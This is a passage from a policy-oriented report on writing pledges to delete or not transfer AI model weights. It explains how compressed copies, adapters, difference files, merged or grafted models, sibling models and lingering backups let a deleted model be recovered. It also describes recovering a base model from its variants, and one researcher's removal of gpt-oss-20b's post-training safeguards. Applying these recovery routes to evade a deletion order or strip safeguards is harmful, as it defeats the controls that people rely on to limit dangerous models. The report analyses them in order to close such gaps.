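Other published copies of the same model do much worse. Kim cites measurements by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. In those tests, files at or below 3 bits solved at most 72 per cent as many DeepSWE jobs as the original, and one 2.5-bit file solved 42 per cent as many. Unsloth used different agent software, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with Kim's, but the compression method probably explains much of a gap this wide.

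| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, six reasoning and coding tests, GPTQ (Lian and colleagues) | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, same tests, GPTQ (Lian and colleagues) | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, nine mixed tests, GPTQ (Zheng and colleagues) | 81.8 | – | 76.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, same tests, after retraining (Zheng and colleagues) | 81.8 | – | 79.2 | 70.7 |
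| Qwen3.8-27B, AIME 2025 and 2026 (Kim) | 97.7 | – | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Terminal Bench, command-line tasks (Kim) | 62.6 | – | 63.8 | 52.4 |

Quantizing a small model to 2 bits with ordinary methods can make it unusable. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model keeps repeating itself and reaches its token limit before it answers. The effect was strong in Qwen3-8B but mild in Qwen3-32B.

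Retraining restores much of the lost performance. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) raised a 2-bit Qwen3-4B from 4.8 to 78.3 on a test of 500 maths problems. Larger models do better here too. The retrained 2-bit models in *ThinkBit* (2026) kept 30 per cent of the original's AIME score at 1.7 billion parameters, 66 per cent at 8 billion and 78 per cent at 14 billion. Pledges are likely to cover far larger models, which would probably lose less than most of these experiments suggest. Dadgarnia and colleagues describe their low-bit versions of trillion-parameter models such as Kimi K2.5 as close to lossless.

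The retraining method that Zheng and colleagues used requires the original model. The compressed model writes an answer, the original supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next word, and the compressed model learns to match them. A developer trying to get round a deletion order could do this the week before the deletion and keep the result, but one who had kept only a crude 2-bit file would need some other source of training.

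For Qwen3.8-27B, a copy stops being a substitute between 2.5 and 2 bits with Kim's method, and at 3 bits or above with most others. The threshold will differ for other models, and has been falling as methods improve.

### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on the message board 4chan. The Decoder reported that early users found it as good as or better than Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most tests. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, whose weights the company had not released.

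Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model (reproduced in TechBriefly 2024). He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers.

The leaked files were all quantized, but this hardly stopped users from modifying the model. They converted the codes to 16-bit numbers, the format that most fine-tuning software expected, then fine-tuned the model and merged it with others. The conversion made the file several times larger but restored none of the lost precision, because every weight kept its rounded value. If the customer had promised only to keep the "full-precision weights" private, its employee could have posted the quantized files without breaking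 that promise.

### Models released at 4 bits

Mistral had a better 16-bit version of Miqu, but some newer models are best known in a 4-bit form, the only one the public gets. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained them with the expert weights already in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight including scales. The experts hold more than 90 per cent of the weights, so the larger model, with 116.8 billion parameters, fits into 60.8 GiB. At 16 bits it would need about 218 GiB.

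The Chinese company Moonshot AI similarly used quantization-aware training for the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking during post-training, and it reports all of that model's benchmark results at 4 bits. With Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, the company started earlier, at the supervised fine-tuning that opens post-training, according to Kimi (2026). Even pretraining at 4 bits looks feasible. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes pretraining a 20-billion-parameter model this way to a loss of 3.3350, against 3.3283 at 16 bits, though the run was short.

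For models released in 4-bit form, the 4-bit file is the original and any 16-bit weights are derived from it, so a definition that assumes the reverse is wrong. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) describes 4 bits as that model's native format. To make a version for its own chips, NVIDIA expanded the 4-bit weights to 16 bits as an intermediate step, then compressed them into NVFP4, a different 4-bit format. The NVFP4 copy scored 90.4 on GPQA Diamond and 71.8 on a long-context test, compared with 90.9 and 71.0 for the original release.

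Some conversions leave the value of every weight unchanged. Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* converted Kimi K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4, and all 85 billion blocks of weights kept exactly the same values. The bytes on disk differ, so a check based on file hashes would miss the copy.

The developer of a natively 4-bit model probably has more precise weights too. Quantization-aware training, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, runs the model on rounded weights but applies the updates to an unrounded set, for the same reason that ordinary training keeps master weights. Anyone with the unrounded set can round it again to get the released model. A pledge about gpt-oss or Kimi K3 would therefore have to cover both the 4-bit release and the unrounded weights, whichever the drafters consider the original.

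### Pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights. A developer can remove whole experts, whole layers or individual weights, and can quantize what is left.

Removing experts suits mixture-of-experts models, because the router can choose among those that remain. The experts hold at least 95 per cent of the weights in the Olmo example, so removing half of them would nearly halve the file, to about 40 GiB at 4 bits. A user removed half the experts from Kimi K2.5 and published the result as *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16*. The average over six general tests fell only from 82.4 to 80.8. Scores fell further on harder tests, from 95.7 to 91.0 on AIME 2025 and from 89.5 to 78.8 on GPQA Diamond. These are one user's measurements, but the pattern is plausible because specialised knowledge may sit in experts that the general tests rarely activate.

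The user also compared 25 of the remaining arrays with Moonshot's release and found them bit-for-bit identical. Someone who had kept the missing experts in another folder could put them back to restore the complete model.

Setting individual weights to zero saves space only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, because otherwise the file must record where each one is. In *Kimi-K2.5-P48-NVFP4-W4A4-Preview*, from the Austrian research group ISTA-DASLab, four of every eight expert weights are zero and the rest are stored at 4 bits. FriendliAI reports an average score of 79.31 for a related release with the same pattern, about 96 per cent of the unpruned model's 82.51. A quicker method that pruned and rounded in one pass kept about 90 per cent of the unpruned model's score.

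Layers can be removed because each one adds its output to a running total that passes through the network, so the layer after a gap still receives a usable input. Andrey Gromov and colleagues found in 2024 that some open models could lose up to half their layers, with a little fine-tuning afterwards, before their scores on question-answering tests dropped sharply. Those scores are fairly insensitive to this kind of damage, and long reasoning would probably suffer sooner.

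A short period of retraining can repair much of the damage from pruning. In 2024 NVIDIA pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the smaller models with up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch would have needed. But NVIDIA, too, used the original model as the teacher, and it was trying to make good small models, not to restore the original's full strength, which may require adding weights back.

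### Recovery cost of compressed copies

| Copy kept after deletion | Estimated recovery cost |
|---|---|
| 8 bits | about 0 |
| 4 bits | about 0, with rare exceptions on long texts |
| 2.5 to 3 bits, careful method | about 0 for the one model tested this way |
| 3 bits, simple method | low, perhaps a few hundredths |
| 2 bits | perhaps 0.2 or less |
| Half the experts or expert weights removed | perhaps 0.2 or less |

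The first three estimates follow from the test scores, since a holder whose copy already has the performance needs no training. The others are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how little training a developer would need to repair a damaged copy without the original to learn from. The developer would expand the codes to 16 bits and train from there, which should be easier than what Zheng and colleagues did, because they had to keep their models at 2 bits throughout. In their smallest model, 100 training steps cut the share of words repeated late in long answers from 21 per cent to about 1 per cent. Redoing all of the post-training would take the equivalent of 0.16 of the full run on Olmo 3 Think's figures, and a short stretch of pretraining beforehand might bring the total to 0.2. A small model that has collapsed completely at 2 bits could need more.

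A pledge that exempts copies below some number of bits as too damaged to matter could exempt a capable model. Someone who had read only Unsloth's results for Qwen3.8-27B might have set the limit at 3 bits, which would have exempted Kim's 8.4 GB file, even though it solves as many programming jobs as the original.

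## Fine-tuned variants, adapters and merged models

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measured this change for a multilingual model that makes decisions instead of writing text. If each weight is one coordinate of a point, the released model lay 1,427 units from zero, and one fine-tuning run moved it 6.3 units, or 0.4 per cent of that distance. In three sample layers, about 93 per cent of the stored numbers had changed, presumably nearly all by a tiny amount. A fine-tuned variant therefore keeps almost all of its base model, even if few numbers in the two files match exactly.

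### Any two of the three files give the third

A variant is its base plus a difference, and the equation works in every direction:

variant = base + difference

difference = variant − base

base = variant − difference

A program can subtract each weight in the base model from the matching weight in a fine-tuned variant and save the results in a difference file. If a weight is 0.250 in the base and 0.253 in the variant, the difference is 0.003, and anyone with two of these numbers can work out the third. A developer that has promised to delete the base can therefore recover it from a variant and the matching difference file.

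Subtracting 16-bit numbers can leave small rounding errors. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) avoid them by comparing the two files bit by bit and recording which bits differ. Flipping those bits in either file gives the other exactly.

Some difference files can turn an older version of a model into a newer one but not the reverse. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes patches that keep copies of a model up to date during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model tries out answers and learns from their scores. Like BitSnap's difference files, each patch covers only the weights that changed. It stores their new values, so applying it to the older version reproduces the newer one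 exactly. The older version can't be recovered from the patch and the newer version, because neither contains the overwritten values.

These patches are small because about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one training step to the next, a figure that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a patch was 140 MB and a full copy was 14 GB. Patches of that size from a 400-step run would take up about 56 GB, and anyone with the patches and the starting model could rebuild all 400 versions.

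### How a low-rank adapter works

An adapter is a difference in compact form. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, changes a weight matrix like this:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the base model's matrix, which training does not change. The matrix B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, and a higher rank allows more varied changes.

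*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, the count is:

| Matrix | Shape | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| B | 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 |
| A | 8 × 4,096 | 32,768 |
| B and A together | | 65,536 |

The adapter has 1/256 as many numbers as the matrix it changes. The share can be smaller for a whole model, because developers often adapt only some of the matrices. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports an adapter size of about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bits per parameter, these adapters take up 5 MB and 162 MB.

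Adapters can be far smaller than this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen2.5-7B that consists of 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. It raised the model's average score on six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1, while retraining all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. The 13-number adapter gave about two thirds of the gain from full retraining, and one with 196 numbers gave 87 per cent. These results came from reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, 13 numbers achieved much less.

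The 13 numbers set how strongly the program mixes certain directions that it calculates from the base model's matrices, so they are useless without those matrices.

A developer can also add BA to W₀ once and save the result. The merged file is an ordinary complete model, as large as the base, and runs without a separate adapter.

### When a difference amounts to the whole model

The value of a difference file depends on who has the base model, and the file's size is a poor guide to it. The best-known example is Vicuna, a chatbot that the research group LMSYS released in March 2023. LMSYS had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers and did not allow them to share the weights. LMSYS therefore subtracted LLaMA's weights from Vicuna's and released only the difference, publishing Vicuna "as delta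 weights to comply with the LLaMA model license" (LMSYS, 2023).

LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the file "cannot be used directly", but LMSYS also supplied a script that added it to LLaMA's weights. The script required no training, and for the smaller model it needed about 30 GB of memory, or less than 16 GB in a slower mode. Someone had leaked LLaMA's weights online earlier that month, so many people without Meta's approval could use the script too. From version 1.3, in June 2023, LMSYS published the complete weights instead.

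LMSYS released only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. This protected LLaMA, at least until somebody shared a complete copy of Vicuna. Anyone could then have subtracted the difference from that copy to get LLaMA. Anybody who already had LLaMA could add the difference to it to get Vicuna, so a pledge not to transfer Vicuna would have failed on the day of the release, although no complete copy of the model had left LMSYS.

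| Model that the pledge covers | The base is public | The base is secret |
|---|---|---|
| The variant | The difference alone is enough, because anyone can download the base | The difference is enough only for someone who has the base |
| The base | Deleting one holder's copies achieves little | A variant holds most of it, and a variant with the matching difference gives all of it |

A deletion pledge should take into account what the holder could still obtain, including by download. If a court orders a company to delete a model it fine-tuned from an open one, the company could erase every complete copy of both models but keep a 5 MB adapter. It could then download the open model again and apply the adapter to restore the fine-tuned model the same afternoon.

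A non-transfer pledge has to cover combinations of files, not just list file types, because whether an adapter completes a model depends on what other files the recipient has. A developer could safely send an adapter for a secret model to a partner that has never had the base. But if another company later sends that partner the base, the two transfers together give it the variant.

### How little a difference needs to store

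Vicuna's difference files were about as large as the model itself, because they stored a number for every weight. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, showed that one bit per weight can be enough. Their method records only whether each weight rose or fell, plus one scale for each matrix, which starts as the average size of the changes:

stored difference = scale × sign of the change

If four weights changed by 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002, the scale is 0.002, and the restored changes are 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The program then adjusts the scales so that the restored model's outputs match those of the original variant. Compressing a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes.

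The stored differences were less than a tenth the size of the full models. When Llama 2 70B Chat was rebuilt from its stored difference, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 52.8 to 51.4, and its score on school maths problems rose from 47.6 to 48.8. At one bit per weight, a difference for the Olmo example would be about 21 GB, a sixteenth of the full model's size. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, rebuilt variants more accurately by giving each row or column its own scale.

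Some variants need more than one bit per weight. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, tested BitDelta on five models with much heavier fine-tuning, and it lost 56 per cent of what fine-tuning had added to the base models' scores. Their own method, which also stores the signs but adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error, lost only 6 per cent at an eighth of the full size. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million maths examples. With more examples, the average change per weight rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the difference became harder to compress. A pledge that exempted difference files below a certain size would therefore tend to exempt lightly trained variants, which may still include the variant the pledge most needs to cover.

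The size of the difference also depends on the type of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning and related methods left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged to within a hundred-thousandth, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, still had 86 per cent of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

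### Recovering the exact base from its variants

A developer might delete the base model and every difference file but keep several finished variants. Subtraction then can't recover the base, because it needs one of the deleted files. However, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that the variants alone can be enough to recover it if the developer made them with LoRA.

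Each variant is the same unknown base plus its own low-rank change. The method, Spectral DeTuning, works on one matrix at a time:

1. Average the variants to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each variant and keep only the r strongest directions of the result. This estimates that variant's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its variant and average the results to get a better guess at the base.
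4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

This works because every variant has the same base, while the adapters differ and each changes the weights in only a few directions. The method does not require training data or running the model. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, it can recover Mistral-7B, an open language model, in under five minutes.

Horwitz and colleagues measured the average squared error per weight, first for a single variant used in place of the base and then for the recovered base:

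| Base model | Variants used | Error of one variant | Error of recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 10⁻⁴·⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 10⁻⁶·⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, variants from supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 10⁻⁸·⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
| Mistral-7B, variants from preference training | 8 | 10⁻⁹·⁹ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

A squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ means a typical weight is wrong by about 10⁻⁸, which is much less than the rounding error in a 16-bit file. The method recovered a few layers less exactly, but the recovered models behaved almost the same as the originals. The Stable Diffusion variants came from a public marketplace, so the method does not depend on specially prepared models.

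The method for recovering a model's original weights from its fine-tuned variants depends on the variants having been made with LoRA. Horwitz and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to be the hardest case, and most variants may be of that kind. Liu and colleagues looked at 2,307 models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20 per cent were described as using only LoRA. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning doesn't produce low-rank changes either, even though it leaves most weights unchanged. Someone with several variants made by reinforcement learning could perhaps recover the original by taking, for each weight, the value that most of them share. However, separate runs tend to change the same weights, so some errors would remain, and nobody seems to have published an attempt.

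Developers may also find ways to block the recovery. *LoREnc* (2026) protects a base model and its adapters with a key derived from the base's strongest directions. Spectral DeTuning failed against this key even with a large collection of adapters, though it succeeded against simpler keys. This protection could help a developer keep a base model secret from its customers, but it would not help enforce a deletion pledge, because the developer would have the key.

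### Restoring the behaviour without the weights

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss-20b and then post-trained it for reasoning and tool use. OpenAI released only the post-trained model. Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris had turned it back into something like a base model.

Morris reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small low-rank change might be enough to bring back the old behaviour. According to the model's page, jxm's *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris trained a rank-16 adapter on parts of three layers, a total of 60 million parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the model. Morris trained it on ordinary web documents, in batches of 16 for 1,500 steps, and then merged it into the weights.

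VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that the researcher, Morris, used eight chips for four days to turn gpt-oss-20b into a model that continues any text instead of answering as an assistant. That is 768 chip-hours, compared with about 250,000 to train the EngGPT2 model from scratch. The new model gave instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse to give, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried.

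Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's "distribution", meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next words, with "some error", but did not claim to have recovered its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because the real base model is not public. Some effects of post-training also remained, as Morris's model sometimes still acted as a polite chatbot when a prompt was formatted as a conversation.

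Spectral DeTuning recovers nearly the same weights as the original model's, which a direct comparison would prove. Morris's method produces a model that behaves similarly to the original but has different weights. A pledge that defines the model by its exact weights would cover only the first result. If the aim is to remove a model that has no safeguards, the pledge must also cover the post-trained versions, since a few hundred chip-hours may be enough to remove their safeguards.

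### Sibling models from post-training

Reinforcement learning can involve several other models, which developers often make from the same weights. Developers usually name these models for their function, so a search for the main model's name could miss them.

| Sibling | What it does | What it usually keeps of the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Gives training a fixed point of comparison, so that the main model doesn't drift too far | All of it, as it was before reinforcement learning |
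| Rollout copy | Writes the answers that the main model learns from | All of it, at most a few steps out of date |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Often every layer of an earlier version, without the part that outputs words |
| Value model | Predicts the score of an unfinished answer | Much the same as the reward model |
| Classifier | Flags harmful requests, for example | Anything from nearly all of it to nothing, depending on the starting model |

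The reference model is the most obvious danger. It is a complete working model that needs only the reinforcement learning to become the finished one. On Olmo 3 Think's figures, recovering the finished model this way would cost less than the 0.16 for all of post-training.

Reward and value models are harder to judge. A language model's last matrix, the head, turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists a value head as another possible output for the same kind of network. To make a reward model, a developer typically takes an existing language model, replaces its head with one that outputs a single score, and trains the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removed head would have 128,256 × 4,096 weights, or about 525 million, which is 6.5 per cent of the model.

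A holder could copy the head from an old checkpoint or train a new one on ordinary text. The other layers have also changed a little, so the model might need some further training. The recovery cost is probably no more than a few hundredths, but this is a guess based on how little training Morris needed for a different repair.

Some sibling models contain none of the main model's weights. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although the largest version of InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters. Newer methods also need fewer siblings. Miahi and Belilovsky used GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, which needs no value model because it compares each answer with others to the same question. For maths and programming, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Miahi and Belilovsky also left out the penalty for drifting from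 a reference model, as other recent work does. The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started still exists, though it may not be called a reference model.

### Merged and grafted models

Merging can combine variants as well as checkpoints from one training run. The simplest way is to average two variants of the same base:

merged model = ½ variant 1 + ½ variant 2 = base + ½ difference 1 + ½ difference 2

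The base is present at full strength, and each difference at half strength. The equation also lets anyone with the merged model and one parent work out the other parent:

variant 2 = 2 × merged model − variant 1

If a merged model is an equal average of two variants, a developer could delete one variant, keep the merged model and the other variant, and rebuild the deleted one, apart from rounding errors. The same is possible with an unequal average if the developer knows the proportions. Other merging methods drop some of the fine-tuning changes first, so the calculation recovers only part of the deleted variant.

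Merged models stay close to their base. *Altair-Nidhogg* compared ten fine-tuned versions of its model, and the distances imply that any average of them lies within 1 per cent of the released weights.

Grafting copies whole parts of a model into a new one. In 2023 Upstage, a South Korean company, built SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. It joined one copy of layers 1 to 24 to another copy of layers 9 to 32, then trained the resulting 48-layer model further. Before that training, anyone could have recovered Mistral 7B by removing the duplicate layers. A developer can similarly turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts by copying part of each layer into every expert. The new model has a different shape and many more weights, but it contains the old one in full until it is trained further.

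A set of files can contain every layer of a model and still not work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model across many participants so that none of them can collect a working copy. The system keeps transforming the weights so that the whole model behaves the same but pieces from different times are incompatible. When the researchers combined such pieces into a complete set of layers for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the result predicted text about as badly as an untrained network. Repairing it took roughly 60 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch.

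Other transformations offer much less protection. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) attacked TaylorMLP, a scheme for publishing part of a model's weights in an altered form meant to hide the originals. Recovering the original weights cost at most $0.22 in computing time for any model tested. A drafter who looked only at the form of the files would probably get both cases wrong.

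### How many models a rule on descendants would reach

The simplest way to cover variants, merged models and grafts is to cover everything anyone has made from the deleted model. The main objection is that such a rule could capture thousands of lawful models. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. These were 99.64 per cent of the language models they counted. The other 1,600 or so were bases, so each base had an average of 277 variants. The true number of variants is probably higher, because some were not labelled as variants. If a court ordered the deletion of every descendant of a popular base, it could destroy the work of thousands of people who had no part in the developer's wrongdoing.

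A pledge could cover a descendant of the deleted model only if someone could easily recover that model from it. This rule would exempt an adapter once nobody has its base, and a classifier so small that it keeps little of the original. But it would exempt very few full variants, because almost all of them contain nearly the whole base.

The objection to covering full variants is strongest for published base models, where a deletion pledge would achieve least. Hundreds of thousands of lawful variants exist because developers published the bases, and deleting a public base from one company's servers leaves copies elsewhere. A secret base usually has far fewer variants, and the developer and its customers hold them, so there is good reason to cover every full variant of a secret base.

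Recoverability also cannot be the only test. A developer with a stronger, unrelated model could match the deleted one at no cost, so a rule based only on recovery cost would require the developer to delete the stronger model too. The test should therefore apply only to files that come from the deleted model or the same training run.

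## Backups, deployed copies, partial copies and copies held by others

A developer with a popular model may have thousands of copies of it, and other organisations may have copies that the developer can't delete. A deletion pledge covers all these copies, so the developer has to know where they are and who controls them.

### From the training cluster to the users

| Where the model is | What is there | Who can delete it |
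|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Pieces that add up to several copies, until the power goes off | Developer |
| Checkpoint storage | Many complete training states | Developer |
| Research and evaluation machines | Full copies and variants, some without safeguards | Developer, if it knows about them |
| Inference servers | One copy in memory per group of chips, often another on disk | Whoever runs the servers |
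| Regional stores and backups | Current and older versions | Developer and its storage provider |
| Cloud partners | A complete copy, often one per region | Partner |
| Government and on-premises customers | A complete copy, perhaps on an isolated network | Customer |
| Outside testers | Usually no files, only access | Tester, if it has any files |

Research and evaluation copies are easy to overlook because people make them informally, and some are more dangerous than the public version. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They therefore have a reason to keep a complete model that refuses almost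 nothing, probably under a different name from the public version.

Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's gradients and internal activity. The developer can provide all of this on its own machines, in which case the evaluators keep their test results but no copy of the weights.

Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, probably hold the most copies. If a developer runs a model on 10,000 chips and each copy needs eight, there are 1,250 copies in chip memory. Operators often keep the weights on each server's own disk as well, so that it can restart without downloading them again, and those copies survive a power cut. Downloaded models can linger in the same way on researchers' computers. Hugging Face's software puts them in a hidden cache folder in the user's home directory, where they stay until somebody clears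 it. (The "KV cache" of an inference server is something else. It holds intermediate results for the current conversations, and a pledge can ignore it.)

### Copies in other organisations' hands

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic operates one service for its Claude models on each of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Google operates a second service on its own cloud, and Amazon operates Bedrock, its marketplace for models. Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the services they operate, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available on Bedrock. Even where a model is retired, this means only that requests to it fail, not that its weights have been deleted.

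According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, such models go into deployment accounts that Amazon owns and runs. Amazon has one account per model provider in each region and copies the provider's software into it. The providers have no access to these accounts. This keeps customers' prompts from the model's developer, but it also means the developer can't delete the copies or check that they have been deleted, and has to rely on its contract with Amazon.

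Some copies are even harder to reach. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on a network for US intelligence agencies that is not connected to the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs in a customer's own data centre, disconnected from outside networks if the customer chooses. A developer that promised to delete one of these models would need the customer's cooperation, and perhaps an on-site visit by someone with a security clearance.

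Hardware can limit what a host can do with a copy. In confidential computing, the chip runs the model in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't inspect and produces signed proof of which code is running there. The *Confidential Inference Paper* on Anthropic's website sets out design principles for such systems, but it covers only the period when the model is running. It gives insecure backups of the weights as an example of what it excludes.

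The developer may not know who has the model further down the supply chain. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how people could get their personal data corrected in or erased from AI models. They point out that companies in the chain typically know nothing about participants more than one step away, though a distributor or host may have fine-tuned the model and passed it on. They call the resulting derivatives "models in the dark".

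How much a developer can do depends on how it distributed the model. If it offers the model only as a service, it only has to change the files in one place. If it gave files to a limited group, it can contact each recipient, and a contract can require them to act. After a public release, neither is realistic. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, according to Grasshoff and colleagues. They suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software companies do, but expect limited enforcement to be an obstacle. A user who wants to keep the old weights could presumably switch the mechanism off.

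A developer can promise to delete its own copies, but it can promise to make its partners and customers delete theirs only if its contracts already give it that right. Partners already have the model when a non-transfer pledge begins, and they may copy it between their own data centres. If Amazon copies a model from a data centre in Virginia to one in Frankfurt, the weights cross a border without leaving the company. The pledge should state whether that counts as a transfer.

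### Why deleted files survive in storage

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes the entry that records where the file is and marks the space as free. The data stays until something else overwrites it. Large storage systems add several layers of protection against accidents, and each can preserve a model's weights after someone deletes them.

A replicated storage system keeps every file on several disks, often in different buildings, and deleting a file normally removes all the copies, though not at once. A snapshot preserves a whole disk as it was at one moment. It takes almost no space at first because it points to the same blocks of data as the live disk, but the system can't reuse those blocks while the snapshot exists. If last night's snapshot includes a 333 GB model, deleting the model from the live disk frees no space, and anyone with the right permissions can restore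 it.

Versioning keeps the old contents whenever somebody changes or deletes a file. On Amazon's S3 storage service, an ordinary delete command in a versioned folder adds a "delete marker" that hides the file, and all its earlier versions remain underneath. Delayed deletion, often called soft delete, keeps the file in a recoverable state for a set time. The large cloud companies publish these periods:

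| Service and setting | What remains after deletion | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, versioning on | Every earlier version | No limit unless the customer sets one |
| Google Cloud Storage, soft delete | The whole file | 7 days by default, up to 90 |
| Microsoft Azure Blob Storage, soft delete | The whole file | 1 to 365 days, as the customer chooses |
| Google Cloud, internal systems | Remnants in live systems, then in Google's backups | About two months, then up to six months in all |
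| Microsoft, after a subscription ends | The customer's data | 90 days, then up to 90 more |
| Amazon's key service | An encryption key awaiting deletion | 7 to 30 days |

Customers can shorten some of these periods, but not the time that Google allows for its own backups to expire. Some settings deliberately prevent early deletion, such as S3's compliance mode, in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file before a chosen date. Companies use it to protect files from ransomware and comply with record-keeping laws. A developer that had locked its checkpoints for a three-year period could meet a 30-day deletion order only by closing the whole account.

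### Backups that outlast the deadline

Suppose a developer keeps daily backups for 35 days and monthly backups for a year, and deletes every live copy of a model on 1 March. The backup from the end of February will last until the following February. If that backup is on Google's cloud, remnants could survive for another six months. A pledge to delete "all copies within 30 days" would be false when it was made, and the engineers who certified the deletion might not realise it.

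The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that erased personal data may stay in a backup until the system overwrites it, provided that the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. This reasoning applies only partly to model weights. An old address in a backup does little harm if nobody looks at it, but a model backup contains the whole model, and its recovery cost is almost zero until the backup expires.

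A pledge should therefore cover scheduled backups but give them a later deadline. It can set one date for deleting live copies and another, based on the longest retention period, for deleting the last backup. Between the two dates, nobody may restore the model, extend the schedule or copy the backup to another system, since a copy would restart the retention period. The developer would certify deletion twice, once for live copies and once for backups. The pledge also needs a rule for orders to preserve evidence, which can interrupt the schedule.

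A court that wants a company to give up the benefit of a model could probably accept a year's wait on these terms, but parties to a treaty about a dangerous model probably could not. For them, the better solution is to encrypt each model under its own key from the beginning, so that destroying the key makes every backup unreadable on the same day, wherever it is. This fails if someone has kept an unencrypted copy or a second copy of the key. There may also be a waiting period before the key is deleted, as there is at Amazon.

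### Missing pieces, locked copies and secret shares

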